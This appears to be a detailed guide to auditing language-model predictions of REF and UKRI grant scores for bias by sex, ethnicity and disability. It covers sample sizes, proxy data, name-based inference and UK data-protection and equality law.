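Before seeing any scores, an auditor can work out how many disabled applicants would be enough to reveal a gap. That number depends on which decision the scores will inform, which groups the auditor compares, what the benchmark is and how small a gap would still matter. Writing these choices down before running any test also stops the auditor from picking the most convenient comparison afterwards.

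### What to compare, and with what

The applications an audit needs depend on the decision the predictions inform. If a funder uses predicted scores to reject the weakest applications early, the audit needs every application in the call, and the main figure to compare is each group's false rejection rate. If the model only breaks ties, the audit needs the few dozen applications near the funding line, and the auditor will probably have to pool several calls to get enough of them. In the REF, funding rises sharply between 3* and 4*, so an audit should check who crosses that boundary as well as who moves up or down the ranking.

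The obvious groups are the protected characteristics for which data exist. When the UK funding bodies examined their own panels' scores in REF 2021's *Analysis of inclusion for submission, representation in outputs attribution and scoring*, they set out to cover age, disability, ethnicity, gender identity, religion, sex and sexual orientation, along with early-career status and recent parental leave. The evidence on prestige is a good reason to add type of university.

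Broad groups are easier to test but can hide differences within them. Over the five financial years to 2023–24, UKRI funded 31% of applications from white lead applicants, 22% from Asian ones and 14% from Black ones. An auditor who merged the Asian and Black groups would report about 21%, because there were nearly eight times as many Asian applicants as Black ones. Combining characteristics makes the groups smaller, so UKRI pairs its other characteristics only with gender, and even then it often adds up five years of data. A workable plan names in advance two or three combinations to test, such as Black women, and only describes the results for the rest.

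The main benchmark for a model is the gap between groups in the experts' scores for the same items, because only that comparison shows whether the model reproduces, amplifies, introduces or reduces a gap. This benchmark leaves out people who never reached the reviewers. For example, universities submitted 76% of their eligible staff to REF 2021 but only 53% of their eligible Black staff. A Royal Society (2025) report on early-career fellowships uses a wider benchmark, comparing applicants with a commissioned profile of the UK postdoctoral researchers who could have applied. UKRI no longer compares its applicants with national staff figures, because some of its calls accept people from abroad or from outside universities. A benchmark like the Royal Society's is useful to a funder, but it can't show how a model affected the scores.

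Comparisons also have to stay within a call or field. Over the same five years, 28% of women and 30% of men who led UKRI applications won funding, but women did as well as men or better in six of the eight parts of UKRI that the figures cover. UKRI warns that overall gaps can arise because groups apply in different proportions to councils with very different success rates. The Science and Technology Facilities Council funds about 70% of its lead applicants and the ESRC about 24%.

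### The smallest gap that matters

The funder has to decide how small a gap still matters by looking at the consequences, because no statistical rule can settle it. Suppose a call attracts 500 men and 500 women and funds the top 20%. If the women's average score is 0.1 standard deviations lower, about 107 men and 93 women win. A funder that would want to know about that difference of 14 awards needs an audit that can detect a gap of 0.1 standard deviations.

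The smallest gap that an audit can reliably detect, in standard deviations, is about

2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items in the two groups. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, which means accepting a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm when there is no gap. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size if it exists.

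An audit of 600 men and 400 women has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.18 standard deviations. With 960 non-disabled and 40 disabled applicants, the gap must be 0.45 for the same chance of detection, although both audits cover 1,000 applications. If the call funds a fifth of applicants, a gap of 0.45 would cut the disabled applicants' success rate to about 10%, or four awards instead of eight, and the audit would still have a one-in-five chance of missing it.

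Adding more people to the larger group barely reduces the smallest gap an audit can detect. With 40 disabled applicants and an unlimited number of others, that gap is still 0.44. To detect a gap of 0.2, an audit needs at least 196 people in the smaller group, however many are in the other. To detect the 14-award difference, it needs about 1,570 men and 1,570 women, which would take just over three calls of that size.

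Comparing pass rates takes more data than comparing average scores, because a pass or fail mark discards most of the information in a score. If 30% of applications pass, a gap of 0.18 standard deviations in average score corresponds to a gap of about six percentage points in pass rate. With 600 men and 400 women, an audit of pass rates can reliably detect only gaps of about eight points or more. False rejection rates need even more data, because they are calculated only from the applications that the experts passed. If the experts passed 180 men and 120 women, and the model wrongly rejects about a tenth of them, the smallest gap the audit can reliably detect is about 10 points, such as 5% for men and 15% for women.

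The auditor also wants to know whether the model's gap differs from the experts', and noise in both sets of scores affects that comparison. If each set has a standard deviation of 1 and they correlate at r, the difference between an item's two scores has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2r). The best model in the 2026 UKRI study correlated with the reviewers' average at 0.26, which gives a standard deviation of 1.22. With 600 men and 400 women, the smallest detectable difference between the model's gap and the experts' is therefore 0.22, compared with 0.18 for a gap in one set of scores. The smallest detectable difference would be 0.08 for a model that correlated with the experts at 0.9, so a change in the gap is easier to detect when the model is more accurate.

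These calculations assume that the items are independent, but they often aren't. Universities attributed an average of 2.18 outputs to each person they submitted to REF 2021, and the funding bodies acknowledge that their analysis counted someone with four outputs four times. If one person's outputs correlate at 0.3, the effective sample size is about a quarter smaller than the number of items, and the smallest detectable gap is about a sixth larger.

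### Testing many groups at once

Suppose a model treats men and women identically in all 34 Units of Assessment. Testing each Unit separately at the 5% level would still produce about 34 × 0.05 = 1.7 false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is more than 80%. Testing nine characteristics in every Unit would take 306 tests and produce about 15 false alarms on average.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 34 tests, the threshold for each result is about 0.15%, and the 2.8 in the formula becomes about 4.0. The table shows the effect of this change in six Units. The counts come from *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026), which sorted REF 2021 journal articles by the sex of the first author.

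| Unit of Assessment | Female first author | Male first author | Smallest detectable gap, one test | Smallest detectable gap, corrected for 34 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical Medicine | 3,777 | 4,847 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Engineering | 2,103 | 7,620 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Physics | 584 | 2,573 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Economics and Econometrics | 128 | 490 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Philosophy | 97 | 289 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
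| Classics | 26 | 22 | 0.81 | 1.16 |

A test in Classics is close to useless because it could detect only a gap of a whole standard deviation or more, which would take an enormous bias to produce. In large Units such as Clinical Medicine, a gap too small to affect anyone much can be statistically significant, which is another reason to decide beforehand the smallest gap that matters.

Kousha and Thelwall tested whether ChatGPT ranked men's or women's papers more favourably than the REF did, and found significant differences in 13 of the 34 Units. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce 13, but it could account for one or two of them, and nobody can tell which.

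A sensible design has one main test covering all the Units, with papers ranked within each Unit, and uses the separate Unit results to decide where to look more closely. For small groups there is little alternative to pooling. Universities submitted 1,075 Black staff to REF 2021, with about 2,000 outputs between them. That is enough to detect a gap of about 0.06 across the whole exercise, if the outputs are independent and the gap is the same in every Unit. Spread evenly over 34 Units, it is 59 outputs each, and the smallest detectable gap is about 0.37. The funding bodies withheld results for any Unit with fewer than 30 observations in a group, and gave no Unit-level results for Black researchers. The drawback of pooling is that gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

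### The records and who holds them

An audit needs one row per paper or application, with the following information.

| Record | Why the audit needs it | Who holds it in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Each expert's score, as well as the average | Measures the experts' gap and their disagreement | The funder, or the REF team while the scores exist |
| Each predicted score, with the model version and prompt | Measures the model's gap and lets others repeat the test | Whoever runs the model |
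| The decision, including early rejection | Gives pass rates and false rejection rates | The funder |
| Call, council or Unit, and topic | Keeps comparisons within a field | The funder |
| Career stage | Separates age and seniority from other differences | The funder, or HESA for university staff |
| Authors' characteristics | Defines the groups | The funder for applicants, HESA for university staff |

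The Higher Education Statistics Agency (HESA) collects staff records from universities. Joining these records to the scores is usually difficult, apart from the question of whether the law allows it. For their 2022 REF study, Thelwall and colleagues had the articles' provisional scores but no personal data linked to them. They say this made it impractical to test for bias by ethnicity, disability or LGBTQ+ status, although they considered these at least as important as gender and career stage. They had to guess gender from the first author's first name.

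The funding bodies, however, used staff identifiers to match 171,408 scored outputs to HESA records, and tested whether the panels' scores differed by ethnicity, disability and gender identity. They found no statistically significant differences across the whole exercise, although women's outputs scored significantly lower in medicine and the life sciences, and in the physical sciences and engineering. If someone had joined the model's predictions to the same file, they could have compared the model's gaps with the panels' for most of these groups. In May 2022 the funding bodies deleted the scores, as their data retention rules required.

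### What departmental averages can and can't replace

Anyone auditing a model on REF 2021 articles today lacks the articles' scores, but the REF still publishes the share of each department's outputs at each grade. Researchers therefore give every article the average score of the department that submitted it. Kousha and Thelwall did this for 89,744 articles and call the result an imperfect proxy.

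A departmental average doesn't show differences between colleagues, and it can even reverse the direction of a gap. For example, if departments A and B submit 100 articles each and women's articles score 0.1 higher than men's in both, giving every article its department's average would make women's articles appear to score lower if more of them came from the lower-scoring department.

| | Women's articles | Men's articles | Women's true average | Men's true average | Departmental average |
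|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department A | 40 | 60 | 3.26 | 3.16 | 3.20 |
| Department B | 60 | 40 | 3.04 | 2.94 | 3.00 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 3.13 | 3.07 | |

Women's articles score about 0.06 higher on average than men's. An auditor who has only the departmental averages would assign 3.20 to 40 of the women's articles and 3.00 to the other 60, for an average of 3.08. The same method gives men's articles an average of 3.12. Men then seem to be ahead by 0.04, but only because more of them work in the higher-scoring department.

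Something like this may have happened with real data. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *Do bibliometrics introduce gender, institutional or interdisciplinary biases into research evaluations?*, had the individual REF scores and found that women gained slightly when scores based on citations replaced the panels' scores. In their 2026 paper, Kousha and Thelwall didn't have the individual scores and found that men's articles had higher citation rates in 21 of the 34 Units. They suggest that the departmental averages may have reversed the direction, and say this weakens their own comparison of ChatGPT with the REF.

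The two results may not conflict as much as that implies. The earlier paper compared women's results under citations with their results from the panels, while the later one compared men's and women's citation rates. If the panels favoured men's articles more than citations did, women could do better under citations than under the panels and still be cited less than men. Either way, the proxy is too weak to show whether a model amplifies a gap of a few hundredths of a grade. If REF 2029 also deletes its scores, any audit of a model used there has to run before the deletion date.

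### Asking people about themselves

The best evidence of a person's characteristics is what they declare. UKRI asks applicants for their age, gender, ethnicity and disability status, and in 2023–24 only 1% to 2% of them withheld their gender. Disability is harder to audit because 7% of lead applicants chose not to answer and only 3% declared a disability.

Applicants who withhold their ethnicity are not a random sample. In 2023–24, 36% of lead applicants who withheld it won funding, compared with 34% of white applicants, 25% of Asian applicants and 13% of Black applicants. The auditor should keep them as a separate group and calculate how much they could change the result. Over the five years, the white and Asian award rates differed by nine points. That difference would fall to five points if all of the roughly 2,900 lead applicants who withheld their ethnicity were Asian, and stay at nine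 if they were all white.

For some characteristics, too few people answer for such a calculation to help. HESA had no information on gender identity for 73% of the staff submitted to REF 2021, and none on sexual orientation for 61%. The funding bodies decided they could not test scores by sexual orientation or religion.

Auditors of current UKRI calls should also ask about the Funding Service, the new application system. It collects sex and gender reassignment separately, whereas the old system offered only male, female or "not disclosed". However, UKRI left the 1,967 applications made through the new system out of the 2023–24 figures while it improved the data collection.

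### Guessing from names

Researchers who can't get declared data usually infer sex from first names. Kousha and Thelwall used a list of British and American names that belong to one sex at least 95% of the time. They discarded every article whose first author had a name not on the list, such as Sam or Pat, or had only initials in the database.

Even a list like this contains some wrong labels. If a random 5% of 1,000 women and 5% of 1,000 men are mislabelled, the group labelled as women contains 950 women and 50 men, and the group labelled as men contains 950 men and 50 women. If the men's true average is 0.20 higher, the labelled groups differ by 0.95 × 0.20 − 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.18. The gap is a tenth smaller, so the audit needs about 23% more items to detect it.

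Labelling errors shrink the measured gap more when one group is small. With 900 men, 100 women and a 5% error rate, the group labelled as women contains 95 women and 45 men, and the gap shrinks by about a third.

*Gender differences in scientific careers* (2021) reports that its method of labelling gender was wrong for 2.4% of the authors it labelled male and 4.2% of those it labelled female, which would shrink a measured gap between men and women by about 7%. An earlier method, tested on the same people, was wrong for 12.3% of the authors it labelled female. *On the lack of women researchers in the Middle East & North Africa* (El-Ouahi and Larivière, 2022) reports error rates of 6.1% and 10.1%, enough to shrink a gap by about a sixth.

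Gender-labelling errors also vary between fields. *Who benefits from altmetrics?* (2023) checked its labels for 400 articles against authors' names and online photographs. Its algorithm misclassified 3% of women in the social sciences and nearly 14% in engineering. A common alternative, gender-guesser, misclassified 28.5% of women in engineering. An auditor using labels like these could find a smaller gender gap in engineering than in sociology only because the engineering labels are worse. The same paper reran its analysis with artificial errors at the rates it had measured, a check that any auditor could repeat with little effort.

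Random errors make a gap look smaller, so a gap that still appears is probably at least as large as it seems. Errors concentrated among certain people are a bigger problem. *The Legibility Gap* (2026), drawing on 4.5 million scientists, reports that gender inference works much worse for East Asian names written in the Latin alphabet than for Western names. Dropping the unclear names reduces the errors but also removes those scientists from the evidence. Using a British and American name list probably has the same effect on REF data. In the physical sciences and engineering, about 15% of the staff submitted in 2021 were Asian, a category that includes many people from outside East Asia.

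Name lists also force everyone into two gender categories. *Any Old Tom, Dick or Harry* (2025) adds that using them confuses a name with the person who has it, and instead measures how strongly a first name is associated with one gender. The right measure depends on the question. Reviewers can react only to what they see, which is often just a name, so a name-based measure suits a test of whether names affect scores. Testing whether women as a group do worse requires knowing each author's gender.

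Ethnicity is harder to infer than sex, and *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues, 2021) treats the inference itself as a possible source of bias. Many Black British researchers have surnames such as Williams or Campbell that are also common among white people, so a 95% rule would discard or mislabel them. Disability can't be inferred from names.

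With most papers, the auditor also has to decide whose characteristics count. More than 70% of REF 2021 outputs had at least one co-author. The 2022 REF study assumed that the first author submitted the article, and Kousha and Thelwall used the first author to represent the whole team. If the true gap depended on the submitting author's sex, and the first author was of the same sex for only 80% of articles, an audit based on first authors would find about 60% of the gap. Kousha and Thelwall repeated their analysis on single-author papers, but the sciences had too few to be useful. Clinical Medicine had ten, out of more than 8,600 articles. Grant audits have an advantage because UKRI holds declared characteristics for co-investigators as well as lead applicants.

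### Working inside the funder's system

Funders rarely let researchers see unsuccessful applications, and KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* describes access to both funded and unfunded UKRI applications as rare. The 2026 study is the best guide to what such access involves.

Thelwall and colleagues worked on a cloud computer that UKRI controlled. They had to convert most of the applications from PDF to plain text before the models could read them. Only UKRI's technical staff could install software, on request, and sometimes they couldn't install what the team wanted, which limited the number of analyses. An auditor should therefore agree the full list of models and statistical software before the work starts, and test them on invented data outside the system.

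The team received the individual reviewers' scores and the panellists' prescores, usually between two and six of each. It could not get the panels' final scores because of restrictions in UKRI's systems. The team mentions no data on the applicants' characteristics, so the study could measure the model's accuracy but not audit it for equality.

Adding those characteristics would have helped with sex but not much with ethnicity. Judging by UKRI's five-year figures, Black researchers led under 1% of applications to the EPSRC and about 2% of those to the ESRC. At those rates, the four calls would contain about 30 applications led by Black researchers, and the smallest gap an audit could detect between those applications and the rest would be about half a standard deviation. An auditor who wants to test for racial bias should ask for data from many more calls, even if that means fewer details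 on each application.

The simplest arrangement is for the funder's staff to link the declared characteristics to the scores and replace names with codes before the auditor logs in. The auditor should expect limits on what can be taken out of the system, and it helps to design the results tables around them from the start. Under HESA's rules, for example, published counts of people are rounded to the nearest five, and averages for seven or fewer people are not published.

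### Scores that anyone can download

Public data avoid these obstacles, but few publishers release reviewers' scores, and most that release any review information do so only for accepted papers. Two exceptions are the F1000Research family of publishing platforms and OpenReview, where the machine-learning conference ICLR posts reviews and scores for both accepted and rejected papers. In grants, the main example is a set of 142 Swedish fellowship applications from 1994, released through a freedom of information request. With so few applications, an audit could detect only a large gap.

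Public data rarely include declared characteristics, so the auditor usually has to guess people's characteristics from their names. A more serious problem is that a language model's training data may include the public reviews. Suppose a model has memorised the scores of 30% of the papers in a test, and its predictions for the others correlate with the reviewers' scores at only 0.2. If its scores are as spread out as the reviewers', the overall correlation will be about 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, more than twice its correlation on the other papers.

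Recall also hides the model's effect on gaps, because recalled scores reproduce the reviewers' gap. If the reviewers had no gap and the model scores women 0.20 lower on papers it has never seen, the auditor will measure a gap of only 0.14. The safest test set is papers whose reviews went online after the model's developers finished collecting its training data. If the developers won't give that date, the auditor can compare the model's accuracy on older and newer papers. A sharp drop on newer papers suggests recall.

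## Consent, confidentiality and data-protection law

UK law lets a funder do most of what an equality audit needs, including linking reviewers' scores to applicants' ethnicity without each applicant's consent. The main limit is that the funder may use the result to change its model or rules, but may not use the linked records to decide what happens to a particular applicant. EU law is similar on research and statistics, but stricter on decisions that a machine makes alone.

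The UK rules come mostly from the UK GDPR (the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that the UK kept after Brexit) and the Data Protection Act 2018. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended both. Most of its data-protection provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) from the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator.

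### Whose personal data an audit uses

Personal data is any information that relates to an identifiable living person. A grant application is personal data about the lead applicant and everyone else it names. A review relates to at least two people, the reviewer and the applicant. UKRI tells reviewers in *How we handle peer review and assessors data* that their opinions may count as both their own personal information and the applicant's. After an Irish trainee accountant asked to see his marked exam script, the EU's Court of Justice likewise ruled in 2017 that the examiner's comments were personal data about both the candidate and the examiner.

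Hiding names doesn't exempt a record from data-protection law. Dycke, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2022), in *Yes-Yes-Yes*, point out that editors know who the anonymous reviewers are, and that a reviewer's expertise and writing can identify them. Applications can also reveal who wrote them, since a proposal usually describes the team's earlier work.

A predicted score becomes personal data about the applicants as soon as someone attaches it to their application. They can then ask the funder for a copy, even if the score came from a trial that had no effect on their funding. According to the ICO's *What are the exemptions for research*, the research exemption applies only if giving people access would prevent or seriously impair the research, nobody uses the work to inform decisions about them, and the published results are anonymous. A funder should plan its trial on the assumption that some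 applicants will read their predicted scores.

A REF output's co-authors also have rights over their data, although they may never have submitted anything. An auditor who guesses their ethnicity from their surnames is handling ethnicity data, and the extra rules for such data apply even when the guess is wrong.

The organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which the law calls the controller, is responsible for complying with these rules. It isn't always obvious which organisation that is, because universities often hand out diversity forms for UKRI schemes. Swansea University's *Equal Opportunities Monitoring* notice for a fellowship round says that the university is collecting the information on UKRI's behalf, while the University of Liverpool's *UKRI Diversity monitoring* notice says that the university will own the data. An auditor has to know which arrangement applies before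 asking anyone for the records.

### The legal basis for linking scores to characteristics

Every use of personal data needs one of the lawful bases listed in the UK GDPR. UKRI relies mainly on "public task", because it needs the data to carry out its functions under the Higher Education and Research Act 2017. The task has to be the organisation's own, according to the government's explanatory notes to the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, so a university that audits UKRI's model can't rely on UKRI's public task. The university can work as UKRI's contractor, on UKRI's instructions, or rely on its own public task of doing research. A private foundation or a conference would normally rely on its legitimate interests, which it has to weigh against those of the applicants.

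Ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation are special category data, so organisations need a second justification to use them and must meet one of a further set of conditions. Loughborough University's *How do the protected characteristics of the Equality Act compare* warns researchers that sex and age are protected characteristics but not special category data. An audit by sex is therefore legally simpler than an audit by ethnicity or disability.

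Two UK conditions for processing special category data suit an audit. The first is equality monitoring, which the ICO's *Special category data* page lists as one of 23 "substantial public interest" conditions. Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018 sets out its wording. The second covers research and statistics.

| | Equality monitoring | Research and statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Checking whether groups get equal opportunity or treatment | Research or statistics in the public interest |
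| Data | Ethnicity, religion or belief, health, sexual orientation | Any special category data |
| Decisions about a particular person | Not allowed | Not allowed, except in approved medical research |
| Likely substantial damage or distress | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| If a person objects | The funder must stop after written notice and a reasonable time | The funder may continue if a public-interest task requires it |

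UKRI states in *How we handle grant applicant and grant holder data* that it processes special category data under its Public Sector Equality Duty. That duty explains why UKRI collects the data, but it isn't one of the legal conditions for processing special category data. The equality monitoring condition seems to fit best. An auditor should ask UKRI which condition it relies on, because the opt-out rules differ between conditions. The notice lists religion, ethnic group, sex, gender identity and sexual orientation as examples of the data UKRI collects. UKRI also asks about disability, so a disability audit would have a clearer basis if the notice named it.

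Consent is usually a worse legal basis for a funder than public task, though asking for it may seem more respectful. Consent counts only if people give it freely, and a researcher who needs the funder's money may not feel free to refuse. The UK GDPR's recitals identify public authorities as bodies with this problem. People can also withdraw consent at any time, which could shrink the dataset during an audit. Those who refuse may differ from everyone else, as the UKRI applicants who withhold their ethnicity do. When the funder relies on public task, people can still decline to answer questions about their ethnicity, but the funder doesn't need their permission to analyse the answers they give.

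The government's survey of the research workforce has used both approaches. In the first wave, the science ministry matched people's answers to UKRI grant records only if they agreed, according to DSIT's *Research and innovation (R&I) workforce survey* notice. The notice for the second wave gives public task as the legal basis.

A funder can avoid most of these rules by collecting diversity data without names, as the government's *Knowledge Assets Grant Fund* (2021) does. It then knows who applied but can't link anyone's ethnicity to their score, so it can't audit the scoring.

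### Reusing scores to test or train a model

Reviewers score applications to help a funder choose between them, not to train or test software. An organisation normally can't reuse personal data for a purpose that is incompatible with the original one. The 2025 Act added Article 8A to the UK GDPR, which lists purposes that automatically count as compatible. Research and statistics are on the list, so a funder with the required safeguards in place needs no separate compatibility assessment, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Are we moving towards a more permissive UK framework for life sciences*.

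Testing a model on past scores fits well within the categories of scientific research and statistical work. Scientific research now covers any work that can reasonably be described as scientific, whether publicly or privately funded. Statistical work qualifies if it produces aggregate results and nobody uses it to make decisions about individuals. A table of score gaps between groups meets both conditions. UKRI's planned trial of AI on past applications should also qualify.

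Training a model for use on live applications is harder to classify. The ICO's draft *What is research related processing* counts using people's information to make decisions about them as evidence against calling the work research. Many of the researchers whose old applications trained the model will apply again. A funder could reasonably argue that the model learned only general patterns from the old applications and scores each new one on its own text. A cautious funder would still do the ordinary compatibility assessment, which covers the link between the original and new purposes, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for the people concerned, and would tell applicants beforehand that their scores may train a model.

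If the funder originally collected the data by consent, it can't use the research route, and the 2025 Act leaves only four ways to reuse the data. The funder can ask for fresh consent, or it can show that the new use ensures or demonstrates compliance with the data-protection principles. The other two ways are public-interest exceptions for cases where the funder can't reasonably be expected to get consent. Fairness is one of the principles, so a funder might argue that an equality audit demonstrates compliance, but the government's own example of such a use, replacing names with codes, is much narrower.

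A compatible purpose is not itself a lawful basis. When a funder passes scores to a university, the funder has to satisfy the reuse rules, and the university needs its own lawful basis.

### Confidentiality and AI tools

Applicants share unpublished ideas with a funder on the understanding that only reviewers and staff will see them, and the funder can break that promise even while complying with data-protection law. UKRI's principles for assessing applications include confidentiality and equality, but they don't cover Research England, the part of UKRI that helps run the REF.

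Funders' rules on AI tools are mostly about confidentiality. UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, as it stood in July 2026, lets assessors use generative AI to improve the language of a review, whereas the November 2025 guidance prohibited even spelling corrections. Assessors still may not enter any part of an application into a tool, or ask one to summarise or evaluate it. UKRI treats entering confidential material into such a tool as a breach of confidentiality and integrity. Under a similar Australian Research Council (ARC) rule, in place since 28 April 2026, assessors may use AI only for grammar, spelling, formatting and readability.

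These rules bind individual reviewers and don't stop a funder from running its own trial. But applicants face the same risk if the trial sends their proposals to an outside company. An auditor can avoid this by running the model offline in a secure environment, as Thelwall and colleagues did for UKRI. Alternatively, a contract can bar the supplier from keeping the text or training on it.

Funders also have to be open about what they do with applications. UKRI's notice to applicants, last updated in June 2023, mentions using AI to check eligibility and to match proposals to reviewers. It doesn't mention AI scoring, so UKRI would need to update the notice before using AI to score live applications.

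### A consent scheme for peer reviews

Consent works better when people can refuse without penalty. In 2021, ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, introduced a scheme based on that principle, asking people to donate their reviews to a public research dataset. Dycke and colleagues designed the scheme and named it "Yes-Yes-Yes" because a review entered the dataset only after three approvals.

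Reviewers consented first, for all of their reviews in that round. The second condition was that the editors accept the paper, because reviews of rejected papers could leak unpublished ideas. Finally, once the authors knew their paper had been accepted, the organisers asked for their consent. Contributors also signed a licence, because people can withdraw consent but can't revoke the licence as long as users keep to its terms. Contributors stayed anonymous unless they wanted credit, as 37% of the reviewers who responded did.

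Dycke and colleagues tracked the reviews from September to November 2021.

| Stage | Reviews | Share of all reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All reviews | 11,621 | 100% |
| Reviewer agreed | 5,656 | 49% |
| Paper also accepted | 1,815 | 16% |
| Authors also agreed | 463 | 4% |

Of 4,138 active reviewers, 2,147 responded and only 6% of those refused, so most of the loss at this stage came from people who didn't answer. Authors were more reluctant. They donated 30% of the 999 accepted drafts and explicitly refused for 37%. Some told the organisers they feared that unfair negative reviews would be published.

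The reviewers' choices barely changed the distribution of scores, but limiting the data to accepted papers shifted it upwards. An auditor could use such a dataset to estimate false rejection rates among the donated papers, but not to compare the groups' pass rates, because every paper in it was accepted. The scheme collected no demographic data, so nobody can tell whether some groups donated more than others. Even if all groups donated at the same rate, small groups would have very few reviews in the dataset. A group whose authors received 2% of the reviews, for example, would have about 232, and a 4% take-up would leave nine.

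*What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (2024) reports that the scheme was still running that year. It suits public datasets, which have to protect authors' ideas and reviewers' names from everyone. A funder that audits its own scores publishes neither, so it can keep far more of its data.

### When a predicted score becomes a decision

The law is stricter when an organisation uses a predicted score to make a decision about a person. Until February 2026, the UK GDPR largely barred organisations from making significant decisions about people by machine alone. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that rule with Articles 22A to 22D, which generally allow such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and give them access to a human who can intervene. Erskine-Fox, in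 *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the shift as one from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new rules don't apply to decisions made before the change.

These rules cover only significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists effects on people's finances and job opportunities as signs of a significant decision, but doesn't mention research grants. Losing a fellowship that would have paid the applicant's salary is probably significant. Losing a project grant may matter less to an established professor, but it could leave a junior researcher on the project without a job. When a decision affects people so differently, the ICO advises applying the safeguards to everyone unless the organisation can reliably tell who is affected. A REF score affects individuals less directly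 because the money goes to the university.

The ICO's draft guidance requires a suitably trained person, with the authority to change the decision, to consider each one before it takes effect. If a model marks 300 applications for rejection and staff read 30 of them, the other 270 are solely automated decisions, because the ICO doesn't accept spot checks as human involvement. The ICO's *Technology* page gives winter 2026 as the date for the final guidance, which the ICO still described as forthcoming in mid-November.

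If a solely automated decision relies even partly on special category data, the funder needs either the applicant's explicit consent, or a contract or legal authority combined with a substantial public interest condition. A funder that gives its model no ethnicity data could still break this rule, because some applicants explain a career break by describing an illness, and health information is also special category data. Giving the model only the research plan reduces that risk.

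EU law still bans significant decisions made solely by automated means, with exceptions for explicit consent, contracts and specific legislation. The UK's new rules, together with its looser rules on reusing data, are the biggest departure from the EU GDPR since Brexit, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*. The EU ban also covers more than its wording suggests. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a lender had refused a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, for how likely the applicant was to repay. The court held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

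By that reasoning, a company that supplied predicted scores to an EU funder could itself be making the automated decision if panels nearly always followed its scores. The UK rules focus instead on whether the panel was meaningfully involved, and UK courts don't have to follow an EU ruling made after Brexit.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts its heaviest obligations on a list of high-risk uses. On a plain reading, the list does not include scoring research grant proposals. The nearest entries cover admission to education, recruitment and the management of workers, and eligibility for essential public benefits. Using predicted scores to appoint or promote university staff would probably count as high-risk, and using them to award a fellowship that comes with a job is a borderline case. The Act can also apply to a UK funder if people use its model's output in the EU, for example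 in a joint call.

Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems process special category data to find and correct bias. The developer has to show that synthetic or anonymous data wouldn't be enough. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other organisations and delete it after correcting the bias. As passed in 2024, the permission covers only systems on the high-risk list, so a funder testing an ordinary grant-scoring model can't rely on it.

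In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI systems they did not build. The same package would postpone the main high-risk obligations from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Both changes need approval from the European Parliament and the member states, so a funder that wants to rely on the wider permission would need to check the current text of the Act. If the wider permission is not available, an EU funder may be able to rely on the GDPR's condition for research and statistics, which depends on each country's law.

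### The duties to test

Equality law gives public funders strong reasons to use the data that data-protection law permits. The Public Sector Equality Duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. UKRI cites this duty in its October 2026 plans for grant assessment.

The most relevant case on software is the Court of Appeal's 2020 ruling on South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, which Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, had challenged. The court held that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, although nobody had proved that the software was biased. The force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent checks, that the software had no unacceptable bias by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial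 reasons, but the court held that this didn't excuse the force. A funder that buys a scoring model from a supplier who won't discuss its training data would be in a similar position.

The ban on indirect discrimination applies to the results. Indirect discrimination happens when an organisation applies the same rule to everyone, such as a cut-off on predicted scores, and the rule puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can justify the rule as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

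The Supreme Court held in *Essop v Home Office* (2017) that people who bring a claim don't have to explain why a rule disadvantages their group. The case concerned a test that civil servants had to pass for promotion. Ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The employer could still try to justify the test. If a predictor produced an unexplained gap, a funder couldn't defend it just by pointing out that the model never saw anyone's ethnicity.

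The ICO expects employers that automate recruitment decisions to test regularly for bias and to review the results monthly, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. In *Our plan of action*, the ICO also promises a statutory code on AI that will cover bias and discrimination. A public funder would therefore be taking a legal risk if it cited data protection as its reason for not testing for bias.

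### Example: linking reviewers' scores to applicants' ethnicity

Suppose a UK public funder wants to know whether its reviewers, and a language model it is considering, score applicants differently by ethnicity. It holds 2,400 applications from four closed calls, three reviewers' scores for each application, and the ethnicity that applicants declared. The UK funding bodies set a precedent for linking such data when they analysed REF scores.

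The funder first writes down its question and its legal grounds. It relies on its public task and, because it plans to repeat the audit every year, on the equality monitoring condition. That condition requires a written policy on how the funder handles the data. It also requires the funder to check whether any applicants have told it in writing to stop processing their ethnicity data. If eight have done so, the funder removes their ethnicity from the audit and reports the number.

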